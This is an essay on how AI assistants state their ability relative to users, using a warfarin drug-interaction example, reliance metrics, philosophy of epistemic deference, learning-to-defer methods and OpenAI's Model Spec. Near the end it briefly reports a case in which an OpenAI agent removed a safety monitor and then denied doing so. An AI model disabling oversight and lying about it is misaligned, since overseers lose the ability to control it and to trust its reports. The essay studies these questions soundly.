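# Honest comparisons of ability between AI assistants and their users

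## The question and the concepts it rests on

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Their users often need to know both what the answer is and how far to trust it. A *competence statement* is anything an assistant says about how good it is at a task or how likely its answer is to be right, such as "I am about 80% sure". A *comparison claim* is a competence statement that sets the assistant's ability against that of the user or a professional, such as "I am more likely to be right about this than your family doctor". Comparison claims can also be implicit. "Please check this with a pharmacist" is one because it implies that the pharmacist is the better judge.

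Suppose a 72-year-old woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin and four other medicines is prescribed the antibiotic clarithromycin. She asks an assistant whether she can take them all together. She thinks she can, because a doctor prescribed them. Her family doctor asks the assistant the same question, and thinks an extra blood test during the course will be enough. A clinical pharmacologist, a specialist in how drugs act in the body, asks it too, and would rather change the antibiotic. Each of them also asks whether to trust the assistant over their own view.

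The assistant can give all three the same advice about the drugs, but probably not the same advice about trust, because they differ so much in what they know. An assistant that tells everyone its judgment is better than theirs may be right about the patient and wrong about the pharmacologist. This is overclaiming, and the harm comes when someone gives up a correct view.

False modesty is the opposite mistake. The assistant tells the patient that she knows her own body best, although its warning is much more likely to be right than her guess, and she ignores the warning. The same words to the pharmacologist could be accurate, or they could be *sycophancy*, which is when an assistant shifts its answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear. The pharmacologist cannot tell which from the words alone.

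The blanket disclaimer "I am an AI and can make mistakes. Please consult a healthcare professional" is always true, but it comes with right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. Its advice is also no use to the family doctor, who is a healthcare professional. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes a psychiatry model that generally leaves drug-interaction questions to clinicians, on the ground that they depend heavily on context. That seems sensible when a patient asks, but it leaves a clinician who asks without an answer.

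Warnings about drugs can fail in the same way as warnings about the assistant. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave the September 2025 version of GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked for serious interactions only. The model listed an average of 7.2 per patient, while a standard interaction checker listed 1.1. The checker found no serious interactions for 17 patients, but the model raised at least one serious alert for each of them. The checker is a reference point and can miss interactions, but a nurse still can't use an alert that appears for every patient to decide which one needs attention.

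### Why comparison claims are harder than statements of confidence

An assistant can say how sure it is by estimating the chance that its answer is right. To compare itself with the user, it must also estimate the chance that this user would answer the same question correctly, and it usually has very little evidence for that.

Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested how much a question reveals about the person asking. They gave GPT-4o the same questions five times and asked it to rate the asker on a five-step scale from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". With simple prompting, it answered "unknown" 83% of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set it did so 28% of the time, and the five runs agreed only moderately (41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement). The test measured the consistency of the estimates, not their accuracy, and "unknown"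 was arguably the best answer because the questions came from exams and had no real asker. Even a stronger model than GPT-4o, which is old, would face the problem that anybody can paste a question full of jargon from the web. Asking the user works better. With an average of 1.2 targeted questions, Cao and Huang's method nearly tripled the accuracy of the estimates.

In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) had seven models estimate the knowledge of 27 people from seven years of a company's Slack messages, then compared the estimates with the people's ratings of themselves. The best model was off by 21 percentage points on average, and having more messages from the same person barely reduced the error. Self-ratings are unreliable, so some of that error may come from people misjudging their own knowledge.

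The assistant's ability can also change sharply between tasks that look alike. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on interactions that clinical pharmacists had checked. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time when it had to say which of two drugs interacts with a third, but only 71.3% of the time when it had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. Llama 3 fell from 81.5% to 68.6%, while MedGemma, a medical model, lost only about five points. In the longer lists, all three did worst on moderate interactions, which call for monitoring. These are small or old models and current ones may do much better, so the percentages matter less than the gap between them. The patient with warfarin has six drugs on her list, so an assistant that quoted her its accuracy on the easier task would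 mislead her, even if the figure was correct.

Even a perfectly measured average can mislead in a given case. Suppose the assistant answers 90 of 100 drug interaction questions correctly and the family doctor answers 80. Ten of the questions depend on something in the patient's notes that nobody typed into the chat, such as poor kidney function, and on those the doctor is right nine times and the assistant three times. The assistant could truthfully say "I am right more often than your doctor", but a patient who relied on that claim to decide whom to trust on those ten questions would be badly misled.

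### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Psychologists often call discrimination "sensitivity", as do Steyvers and Peters (2025) in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*.

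Take ten drug questions and three assistants, each of which gets seven right and three wrong.

- Assistant A gives 70% confidence to all ten answers. Its calibration is perfect, since 70% of the answers are right. Its discrimination is nil, since the three wrong answers look exactly like the rest.
- Assistant B gives 95% to the seven right answers and 85% to the three wrong ones. Its discrimination is perfect. Its calibration is poor: average confidence is 92%, and the answers it gives 85% to are never right.
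- Assistant C gives 100% to five answers, all of them right, and 40% to the other five, of which two are right. Its calibration is perfect and its discrimination is good.

A common measure of discrimination, the area under the curve (AUC), is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. B wins all 21 and scores 1. C wins 15 and ties six, which makes 18 out of 21, or 0.86. To measure calibration, computer scientists often group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For B that gives 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 85, or 29 percentage points.

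According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), poor calibration makes a user misread a confidence score, while a total lack of discrimination makes the score uninformative. B's user can learn from experience to check answers scored at 85%, but A's user can't learn which answers to check, however much experience they have.

A's flat 70% is useful for comparison to listeners who have a fair idea of their own accuracy, so "entirely uninformative" is a slight overstatement. A patient who would be right half the time can infer that following the assistant is the better bet, and a pharmacologist who would be right 95% of the time can infer that it isn't. The blanket disclaimer has the same weakness as A and doesn't give a figure at all.

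### Reliance, right and wrong

Relying on advice is different from trusting it. A doctor can distrust an assistant and follow it anyway because the waiting room is full. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the decision to rely on advice to three things: how likely the person thinks the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. An ordinary confidence statement bears on the first of these, while a comparison claim also bears on the second, so it can help or mislead the person more.

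*Over-reliance* is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting AI advice that is right. *Appropriate reliance* is following the advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To measure this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. They then calculate two rates:

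$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

The abbreviations stand for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Suppose the family doctor works through 20 interaction questions in this way.

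| Doctor's first answer | Assistant's advice | Questions | Doctor's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 |

She corrected four of the five errors that the advice could have fixed, so her RAIR is 80%. She kept one of the four right answers that the advice contradicted, so her RSR is 25%. With the assistant's help, she went from 12 right answers to 13. But the assistant alone also gets 13, so her medical knowledge added nothing to the final score. If she had kept three of those four right answers, she would have finished with 15.

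That would have been *complementarity*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. It depends on both rates. A doctor who accepts all of the assistant's advice has an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and ends up exactly as good as the assistant. If she accepts none of it, she does only as well as she did without it.

The problem would have been hard to see without the doctor's first answers. Her final answer matched the assistant's on 12 of the 13 questions where the assistant was right, but she already had the answer on eight of those, so the matches overstate how well she used its advice. The two-step method can't score people who have no view to begin with, including many patients who ask about their medicines.

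Measured RAIR and RSR vary a good deal. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 100 people who received AI advice without explanations sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Their RAIR was 30% and their RSR 72%. This is clear under-reliance, though some stubbornness was reasonable because half the advice was wrong by design. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a more even balance among 46 physicians answering dermatology questions. The physicians took correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (65%).

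Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten studies measured only whether people's final answers followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two measured whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. The choice changes results. If the doctor and the assistant are both wrong and she stays wrong, the older, first method counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' two rates leave the case out. Schemmer and colleagues also reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results that reach complementarity, a much stricter standard than the everyday definition. Of the 22 studies, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, so they are weak evidence about how a pharmacologist would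 behave.

*Automation bias*, which psychologists first studied in pilots and other operators of automated systems, is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It is one of several causes of over-reliance, since a doctor can also check carefully and still believe a plausible mistake. Chanda and colleagues expect automation bias to produce a high RAIR and an RSR near zero, but their physicians did not fit that pattern.

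*Deference* means adopting another's judgment in place of one's own because one thinks the other is more reliable. It is sometimes sensible even when it produces a high RAIR and a low RSR. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random, with no pattern a person could spot, the most accurate policy is to always follow whichever party is better on average. Judging case by case improves accuracy only when the person can recognise some of the errors. So "I am usually better than you at this" could be all the patient needs to hear, while the pharmacologist, who can recognise some kinds of mistake, needs to hear where the assistant tends to go wrong.

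### User agency, and three ways to lose it

Accuracy can't be the only measure of a good answer to the trust question, because a patient who simply obeys a perfect assistant would score perfectly. *User agency* is a person's ability to understand, decide and act for themselves, including the skill to check and overrule advice. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment, and tests assistants on six behaviours that should support it. These include leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning, and an assistant can do either without the other.

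*Althea* (2026) adopts a stricter view from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, that a system that gives someone a verified conclusion has substituted for their agency, even if the conclusion is accurate. Applying this view to every question would be exhausting. The family doctor with a full waiting room wants an answer about clarithromycin, and a guided lesson would serve her poorly. She loses little by accepting one answer, but she may lose more over time, depending on what she gives up.

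The patient gives up the decision if she stops taking a tablet because the assistant told her to, though she can take the decision back tomorrow. People hand decisions to doctors all the time, often wisely, so giving up a decision matters mostly when they didn't mean to do it or had poor grounds.

People can keep formal authority over a decision after losing the ability to check the advice behind it. A doctor who signs off on advice without the time, sources or knowledge to test it is still responsible for it, but her signature no longer protects anyone. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that participants' confidence in verifying answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1% over three waves of a study, and attributes the drop to skill erosion. That may be right, but the figures are self-reported, and confidence could also have fallen because participants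 learned how hard checking is, in which case they became better calibrated.

The skill itself fades more slowly. *Brainrot* (2026) describes deskilling as a gradual, partial loss as people get less practice. Ibrahim and colleagues aren't very worried about narrow losses, such as slower mental arithmetic since the pocket calculator, because calculators are reliable and arithmetic is a contained skill. They worry more about language models, which are less reliable and affect reasoning, writing and judgment at once, the same abilities a person would use to notice a bad answer.

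A doctor who stops working out drug interactions because the assistant is better at it may be worse at it herself in five years. That would widen the assistant's advantage and leave her less able to judge the claim that it is better. It is unclear how likely this is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether reduced practice leads to lasting loss of skill, and for which users and tasks.

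## Theory: when one judge should defer to another

Philosophers who write about expertise mostly agree that people should often defer to someone who knows more. They disagree about whether people should then set aside their own reasons or weigh them alongside the expert's judgment. An assistant's designers face the same choice, because the assistant can advise users to take its answer or to add it to what they already know.

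### Replacing one's own reasons, or adding to them

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with a weather forecaster. A listener who treats her as an *expert*, in Elga's sense, simply adopts her probabilities: if she gives rain a 60% chance, so does he. He defers both to her information and to her judgment, meaning the way she draws conclusions from information. But suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds. Then he should believe what she would believe if she knew about it. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this second way a *guru*. If P stands for the listener's probabilities, P′ for the forecaster's, H for rain and X for what only he knows, the two rules are:

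$$\text{expert: } P(H \mid \text{she has } P') = P'(H) \qquad \text{guru: } P(H \mid \text{she has } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

A patient on warfarin does best to treat a good assistant as a guru, deferring to the answer it would give if it also knew what she knows. It may know far more about drugs than she does, but only she knows that she stopped one of her tablets last month. She can tell the assistant this and get a revised answer. Because she doesn't know which facts matter, an assistant that asks about them helps her more than one that only reports its confidence.

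The pharmacologist shouldn't treat the assistant as either, because she has no reason to rank its judgment above her own on every question. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right for anyone. For example, people would be right to stop listening to a weather forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants.

Elga has a different rule for partly trusted advisers. When two people disagree, each should ask how likely they would have thought they were to be right if they had been told, before working on the question, that a disagreement like this would arise. For example, if one diner calculates her share of a modest bill as $28 and her friend gets $280, she can keep her answer, because she would have said beforehand that an absurd-looking answer is probably wrong. But she can't count every disagreement as her friend's mistake and then conclude from many of them that she is better at arithmetic.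 Elga calls this bootstrapping. An assistant that counted every user who contradicted it as wrong would make the same error and would soon rate itself above everyone.

Linda Zagzebski's view is much stricter. Baril's review of her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, quotes its central thesis that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons rather than just adding to them. The person is entitled to defer in this way if she conscientiously judges that she will do better by believing the authority than by working things out herself. Thermometers and GPS systems can be authorities in this sense, so presumably an AI assistant can too.

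The main argument for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He argues that someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight will match the authority's error rate only where she ends up agreeing with it. Where she still disagrees, she keeps her own, higher error rate, so she can reach the authority's level only by following it every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time, while people bet on green only 75% of the time and are right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

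Lackey (2018) gives two good replies in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. First, someone can follow an authority every time without discarding her own reasons, by letting the authority's word outweigh them, and she will be right just as often as if she had discarded them. Second, "follow the authority, except when you know it is wrong" is a better rule than "always follow the authority", but nobody can apply the exception after setting aside everything else she knows. Zagzebski accepts that a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour may stop being an authority. Lackey thinks that checking for such cases is already a form of weighing the authority's word against other reasons.

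Lackey also points out that a person who has ignored all other evidence has little to fall back on if she later rejects the authority. Someone who relies on a commercial product could easily end up in that position, because its maker can change or withdraw it.

Raz and Lackey disagree less than they seem to. Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available, which is nearly true for the patient but clearly false for the pharmacologist. Lackey's exception improves accuracy only if the person's feeling of knowing better is reliable. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, raises a problem that mostly affects professionals. If the pharmacologist and the assistant already agree, replacing her own reasons with the assistant's answer would mean giving up a good understanding of the interaction for "the assistant says so". In an earlier paper, *To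 preempt or not to preempt*, Lackey held only that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's. By 2018 she wanted people to treat every expert as an adviser whose word is evidence to weigh.

An adviser should be able to answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a colleague's word. She knows the diagnosis but can't defend it, and Lackey thinks she shouldn't flatly assert it. By the same standard, an assistant that claims to be a better judge than the user should be able to give evidence for that claim. Lackey also suggests judging advisers by how clearly they explain things, but this is risky with language models, which can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

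Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI and comes down on the side of weighing. By default, users should defer to a system with a proven advantage. They should hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

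The pharmacologist can check all four. The patient can check the last, and perhaps the third if she calls a pharmacist, but she doesn't know where the system has proved reliable or what errors it tends to make, though an honest assistant could tell her. Lange worries that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that would warn a user of failure. This worry applies more to a scan classifier than to a chat assistant, which can express plenty of doubt, though that doubt may not match its errors.

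Doubt of that kind also causes a technical problem. An adviser who isn't sure she deserves deference is called "modest", and according to *Deference done better*, formulas in the style of Elga's expert rule become inconsistent when applied to modest advisers. The paper instead defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with their opinions rather than one's own. The patient might have that preference for all decisions about drug interactions, but the pharmacologist would have it for only some, so she isn't deferring in this sense.

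### How a novice can choose between experts

When a patient's AI assistant warns her about a drug combination that her doctor prescribed, she has to decide which of them to believe. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, signs of bias, and track records.

She can't check most of the arguments, because they rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can assess. She can notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman calls this a modest sign of expertise and warns that quick, polished replies can give the same impression without it.

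Goldman shows that a second opinion is worthless if the second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Asking the same AI model twice, or asking two models that learned from much the same text, may come close to that. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and objects to an assumption in the proof. The arithmetic still works wherever the two chances of agreement are equal, so it helps to know how often a second assistant catches the first one's mistakes.

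As an example of bias, Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies that sell AI assistants also gain when users think the assistant is better than their doctor, so such claims need support from independent measurements.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because claims that only experts can judge now can often be checked by others later. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will see an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. A warning against taking two drugs together is harder to check. If a patient takes both and feels fine, the warning may still have been right, since it was about a risk. To check it, she would need results from many patients, which she can get only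 from someone else's study.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't use Goldman's criteria to build trust from nothing. Well-prepared debaters can seem more convincing than real experts, and it takes expertise to judge whether a consensus is suitably independent. Levy says people instead use the criteria to extend trust they already have to new sources. The pharmacologist can test the assistant on 20 drug interactions she knows thoroughly, but the patient can't, so the people who most need a comparison claim are the least able to check it.

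### Two judges who disagree

Elga's rule asks for the chance of being right given a disagreement. Take a user who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and assume that their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| User wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

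The AI and the user disagree on 34 of the 100 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those, or 79%. This is below its overall accuracy of 90% because disagreement is evidence that the AI is wrong. The user contradicts it on 70% of the questions it gets wrong but only 30% of those it gets right. When the two agree, they are right on 63 of 66 questions, or 95%.

The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal. If *b* is the share of questions that both get right, the AI is right in this share of disagreements:

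$$\frac{0.9-b}{(0.9-b)+(0.7-b)}$$

With these two averages, *b* can be anywhere from 60% to 70%.

| Both right | They disagree | AI right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 75.0% | 100% |
| 63% | 34% | 79.4% | 95.5% |
| 69% | 22% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| 70% | 20% | 100% | 87.5% |

When both are right on 69% of questions, they tend to fail on the same hard ones, and the user is right and the AI wrong on only 1 question in 100. Her agreement is then no reason to trust an answer more, because the answers they share are right 88.5% of the time, slightly less often than the AI's answers in general. Even an assistant that knew both averages perfectly couldn't tell her how much a disagreement means, because that depends on how much their errors overlap.

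In every row the AI is more likely to be right, so a user with no other information should follow it. The greater the overlap, the stronger her reason for overruling it must be. With independent errors, the odds in a disagreement are 27 to 7 in the AI's favour. A feeling of certainty then justifies overruling the AI only if it is nearly four times as common in the disagreements where she is right as in those where she is wrong. At 69% overlap, it would have to be 21 times as common.

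If a pharmacologist who is right 95% of the time uses the same AI, and their errors are again independent, the two disagree on 14 questions in 100. The AI is right on only 4.5 of those, or 32%. It is as accurate as before, but when they disagree, the human is now more likely to be right.

### Better on average, worse on this case

Averages also hide differences between kinds of case. Suppose the AI is right on 98% of 80 routine cases and 55% of 20 unusual ones, while the user is right on 80% of each kind.

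| Right answers | 80 routine cases | 20 unusual cases | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| AI alone, or always following it | 78.4 | 11 | 89.4 |
| AI on routine cases, user on unusual ones | 78.4 | 16 | 94.4 |

The assistant can truthfully say "I am better than you on average" here, because it leads by more than nine points. But a user who always defers to it for that reason gives up five right answers in 100, all on unusual cases, where she is much the better judge. It would be more useful for the assistant to say that it is better on common combinations and that she is better when something about the patient is unusual.

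She has to recognise the unusual cases, though not perfectly. Taking over an unusual case gains her 0.25 of a right answer on average, and taking over a routine case by mistake loses her 0.18. If she spots ten of the 20 unusual cases and mistakes eight routine ones for unusual, the total is 90.5 right answers, still better than always following the AI. If she mistakes 16, the total drops to 89.0, which is worse than always following it. Lackey's "except when you know it is wrong" therefore helps a user who mistakes eight routine cases but harms one who mistakes 16.

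People may also carry over their estimate of an AI's average accuracy from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed from task to task, but each additional ten points in someone's estimate at the end of one task went with a starting estimate three to four points higher on the next.

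### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have turned the division of cases into a training problem. In *learning to defer*, a system either answers a question or hands it to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the problem, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out a training method that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, arrives at the best rule. If every error costs the same, the system should hand over a case *x* when

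$$\max_y P(Y=y \mid X=x) \;\le\; P(M=Y \mid X=x)$$

*Y* is the true answer and *M* is the person's answer. The left side is the chance that the system's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the person's answer is right, both given what the system can see. In the mixed example, the system keeps the routine cases, where it is right 98% of the time and the person 80%, and hands over the unusual ones, where it is right 55% of the time and the person 80%. This gives the 94.4%.

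An older approach defers to the user whenever the system's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, regardless of the user's ability. It would send the same questions to a patient as to a pharmacologist. Most blanket advice to "consult a professional" is also given regardless of who is asking.

To use Mozannar and Sontag's rule, a system needs an estimate of how accurate this person is on this kind of case. Their method learns this from past cases that record the question, the true answer and the person's answer. It treats "hand over" as one more possible answer, and rewards the system for choosing it on cases the person got right. The system can then specialise in the other cases. In one of their examples, a person is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and a simple model does best by ignoring that group and learning the other. The same model trained to be accurate on all cases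 would do poorly on both groups. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the training method still penalises the system for wrong answers on cases it hands over, so a model with limited capacity can miss the best division of labour.

A chat assistant has almost none of this information. It hasn't seen the family doctor answer hundreds of interaction questions with known answers, and it can't infer much from the wording of one question, as Cao and Huang found. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists later methods that choose among several experts or defer to a population of people. An assistant could adapt the second approach by using typical figures for patients, family doctors and pharmacologists, but it would misjudge anyone who isn't typical.

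The person may also have information that the system lacks. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this, but the system can only learn how often such information helps across cases that look the same to it. If the doctor has the patient's kidney results and nothing in the assistant's input shows that they matter here, the rule may leave the assistant with a case that should go to the doctor. The assistant could often fix this by asking, "Do you have recent kidney results?"

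The rule also requires calibration. An assistant comparing itself with someone else needs its confidence to match how often it is right. Assistant B in the earlier example had perfect discrimination, but it would never defer to a doctor who is right 80% of the time, because it is 85% confident even in its wrong answers.

### When a person and an AI together beat both

Learning to defer gives each case to one judge, but in a chat the user usually has her own view, sees the assistant's answer and then decides. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out when this produces complementarity, which they also call synergy.

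They consider yes-or-no questions. Assume first that when the person and the AI agree, the final decision is the answer they share. Then synergy occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

- *Human correction*: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more than half the time.
- *Algorithmic correction*: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person is wrong more than half the time.

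The proof is mostly counting. The team's score minus the AI's score equals the number of times the person rightly overruled the AI minus the number of times she wrongly did so. The team's score minus her own score equals the number of mistakes she fixed by following the AI minus the number of right answers she gave up by following it. For the team to outscore both the AI and the person, both differences must be positive.

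The family doctor with 20 interaction questions switched from her first answer to the AI's on seven of them. This fixed four mistakes but lost three right answers, so she gained one point on her own score. She overruled the AI twice, once rightly and once wrongly, so she finished level with it on 13. Algorithmic correction therefore holds, and human correction narrowly fails.

If the AI is better on average and the person always keeps an answer they both reached, human correction is the only condition left to check. To check it, she needs to find out the true answers afterwards and see whether she was right in more than half of the cases where she overruled the AI.

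Good reliance rates don't guarantee that a user with AI advice will do better than the AI alone. In the earlier example, the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors. Over 100 questions, if she accepts 20 of the 27 right corrections and resists five of the seven wrong ones, her RAIR is 74% and her RSR is 71%. Both look good, but she overrules the AI wrongly seven times and rightly five times, so she gets 88 answers right, two fewer than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call reliance appropriate when users follow right advice and resist wrong advice, each more often than not. They prove more generally that appropriate reliance leads to synergy only under further conditions.

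The more often a team's members are wrong on the same questions, the less the team can gain by choosing between their answers. If their errors are independent, at least one of the two is right on 97% of questions, so perfect choices would add seven points to the AI's 90. If both are right on 69% of questions, perfect choices would add one point, and at 70% they would add none. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that a rule for combining two judges generally can't produce synergy if it uses only their overall accuracies.

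People sometimes reject an answer that they and the AI both gave. Campagner and colleagues extend the result to cover this case, where the net gain from each kind of correction must exceed the net loss from rejecting shared answers.

They found synergy in three of seven sets of clinical data. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction failed. By their own counts, clinicians there kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but accepted only 16% to 41% of its right corrections. These figures suggest that the clinicians mostly failed by overruling the AI too often, although the researchers describe the failure as a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. Advice to be more sceptical of a strong AI would probably have made the clinicians less accurate.

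### What the theory cannot settle

All these results assume that somebody has decided what counts as an error and how bad each one is. Missing a dangerous bleed is worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test, and the patient and her doctor may disagree about how much worse. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula can weight errors differently, but someone has to supply the weights.

The more accurate judge also isn't automatically accountable for the outcome. If the patient bleeds, her family doctor has to explain the decision to her. Lange argues that even if only accuracy matters, there is a reason to keep people in control, because someone has to notice when a case is beyond the AI's ability. That reason weakens as the AI improves, and in the example with 69% overlap, human control could add one point at most. A case for human control based on accountability doesn't weaken as the AI improves,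 but it needs a moral or legal argument that a comparison of error rates can't provide.

Deciding for oneself can also have value apart from getting the answer right. Baril suggests that understanding one's own reasons on important matters, especially moral and religious ones, is part of living well. Few people would feel diminished by taking an authority's word on whether clarithromycin is safe to take with warfarin. But a patient deciding whether to stay on a drug that may prolong her life and makes every day miserable is also deciding which life she prefers. An assistant can be a better judge than she is of what the drug will do and still have no standing to say which life she should prefer.

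The calculations also hold everyone's ability fixed. If the user in the mixed example leaves the routine cases to the AI for years and her accuracy on unusual cases falls from 80% to 55%, the team's score drops from 94.4 to 89.4, no better than the AI would score alone. Researchers have begun to look for such losses among clinicians. Lange expects that watching for exceptions will keep experts in practice. This is plausible but untested, and a few unusual cases may not be enough practice.

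She could instead do ten of the 80 routine cases herself. That would mean 1.8 fewer right answers in every 100 today. Whether the practice is worth that loss depends on how fast her skill fades without practice and how often she will need the skill. None of these models includes either factor.

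## What developers and regulators ask assistants to say

Even an assistant that knew exactly how its accuracy compared with a user's would need a policy on when to mention the comparison. AI companies write such policies and train their models on them. OpenAI publishes its own in the Model Spec, which describes how the models behind ChatGPT should behave. The version released on 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) has no rule written specifically for such comparisons, but several of its rules are relevant.

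The rules are ranked, and when two conflict, the higher-ranked one applies. A few are absolute, but most are defaults, which developers (the people who build apps on OpenAI's models) or users can switch off.

| What OpenAI asked for in October 2025 | Rank | Who can switch it off, besides OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Information instead of definitive medical, legal or financial advice | Developer | Developers, explicitly |
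| Honesty about knowledge, confidence and capabilities | User | Developers and users, explicitly |
| Humility without downplaying capabilities | User | Developers and users, explicitly |
| Uncertainty in everyday words | Guideline | Developers and users, even by context alone |
| No excessive hedging or disclaimers | Guideline | Developers and users, even by context alone |

The Spec is good evidence of OpenAI's intentions but not of how its models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour. Training can lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach the wrong thing, or miss situations that only arise in real use. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a recent case in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, although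 the honesty rule covers a model's own actions. Only tests can show whether models treat experts and lay users as OpenAI intends.

### Candour about ability

OpenAI asked its models to be "forthright" about their knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, especially where a reasonable user might find the information surprising or consequential. It also counted deliberately withholding information as lying if that information would materially change the user's understanding.

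Suppose tests had shown that the assistant catches far more drug interactions than patients do, and the woman on warfarin dismisses its warning because she thinks chatbots are toys. The assistant's track record would be consequential for her and probably surprising, so the rule seems to require the assistant to mention it, even though she hasn't asked. Telling her that she knows her own body best would break the same rule, because OpenAI banned even white lies.

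Other passages are meant to prevent boasting. In one, OpenAI asks the model for humility "while not downplaying its own capabilities and potential", and in a style guideline it tells models to avoid self-aggrandizing language. OpenAI also barred its models from pursuing revenue for the company. On paper, this ban addresses part of Goldman's worry about biased experts, since a model is not allowed to tell a patient that it is better than her doctor just to keep her subscribed.

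Developers can switch off the honesty default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its bot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the bot complies, though OpenAI warns that misleading people like this may break its usage policies. A clinic could presumably tell its assistant never to compare itself with the clinic's doctors. The assistant should then admit that it can't make the comparison, just as a bot restricted to metric units should admit that it can't answer in miles. But if the clinic marked the instruction as confidential, the patient might never learn why the assistant wouldn't compare itself with the doctors.

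### When to voice uncertainty, and in what words

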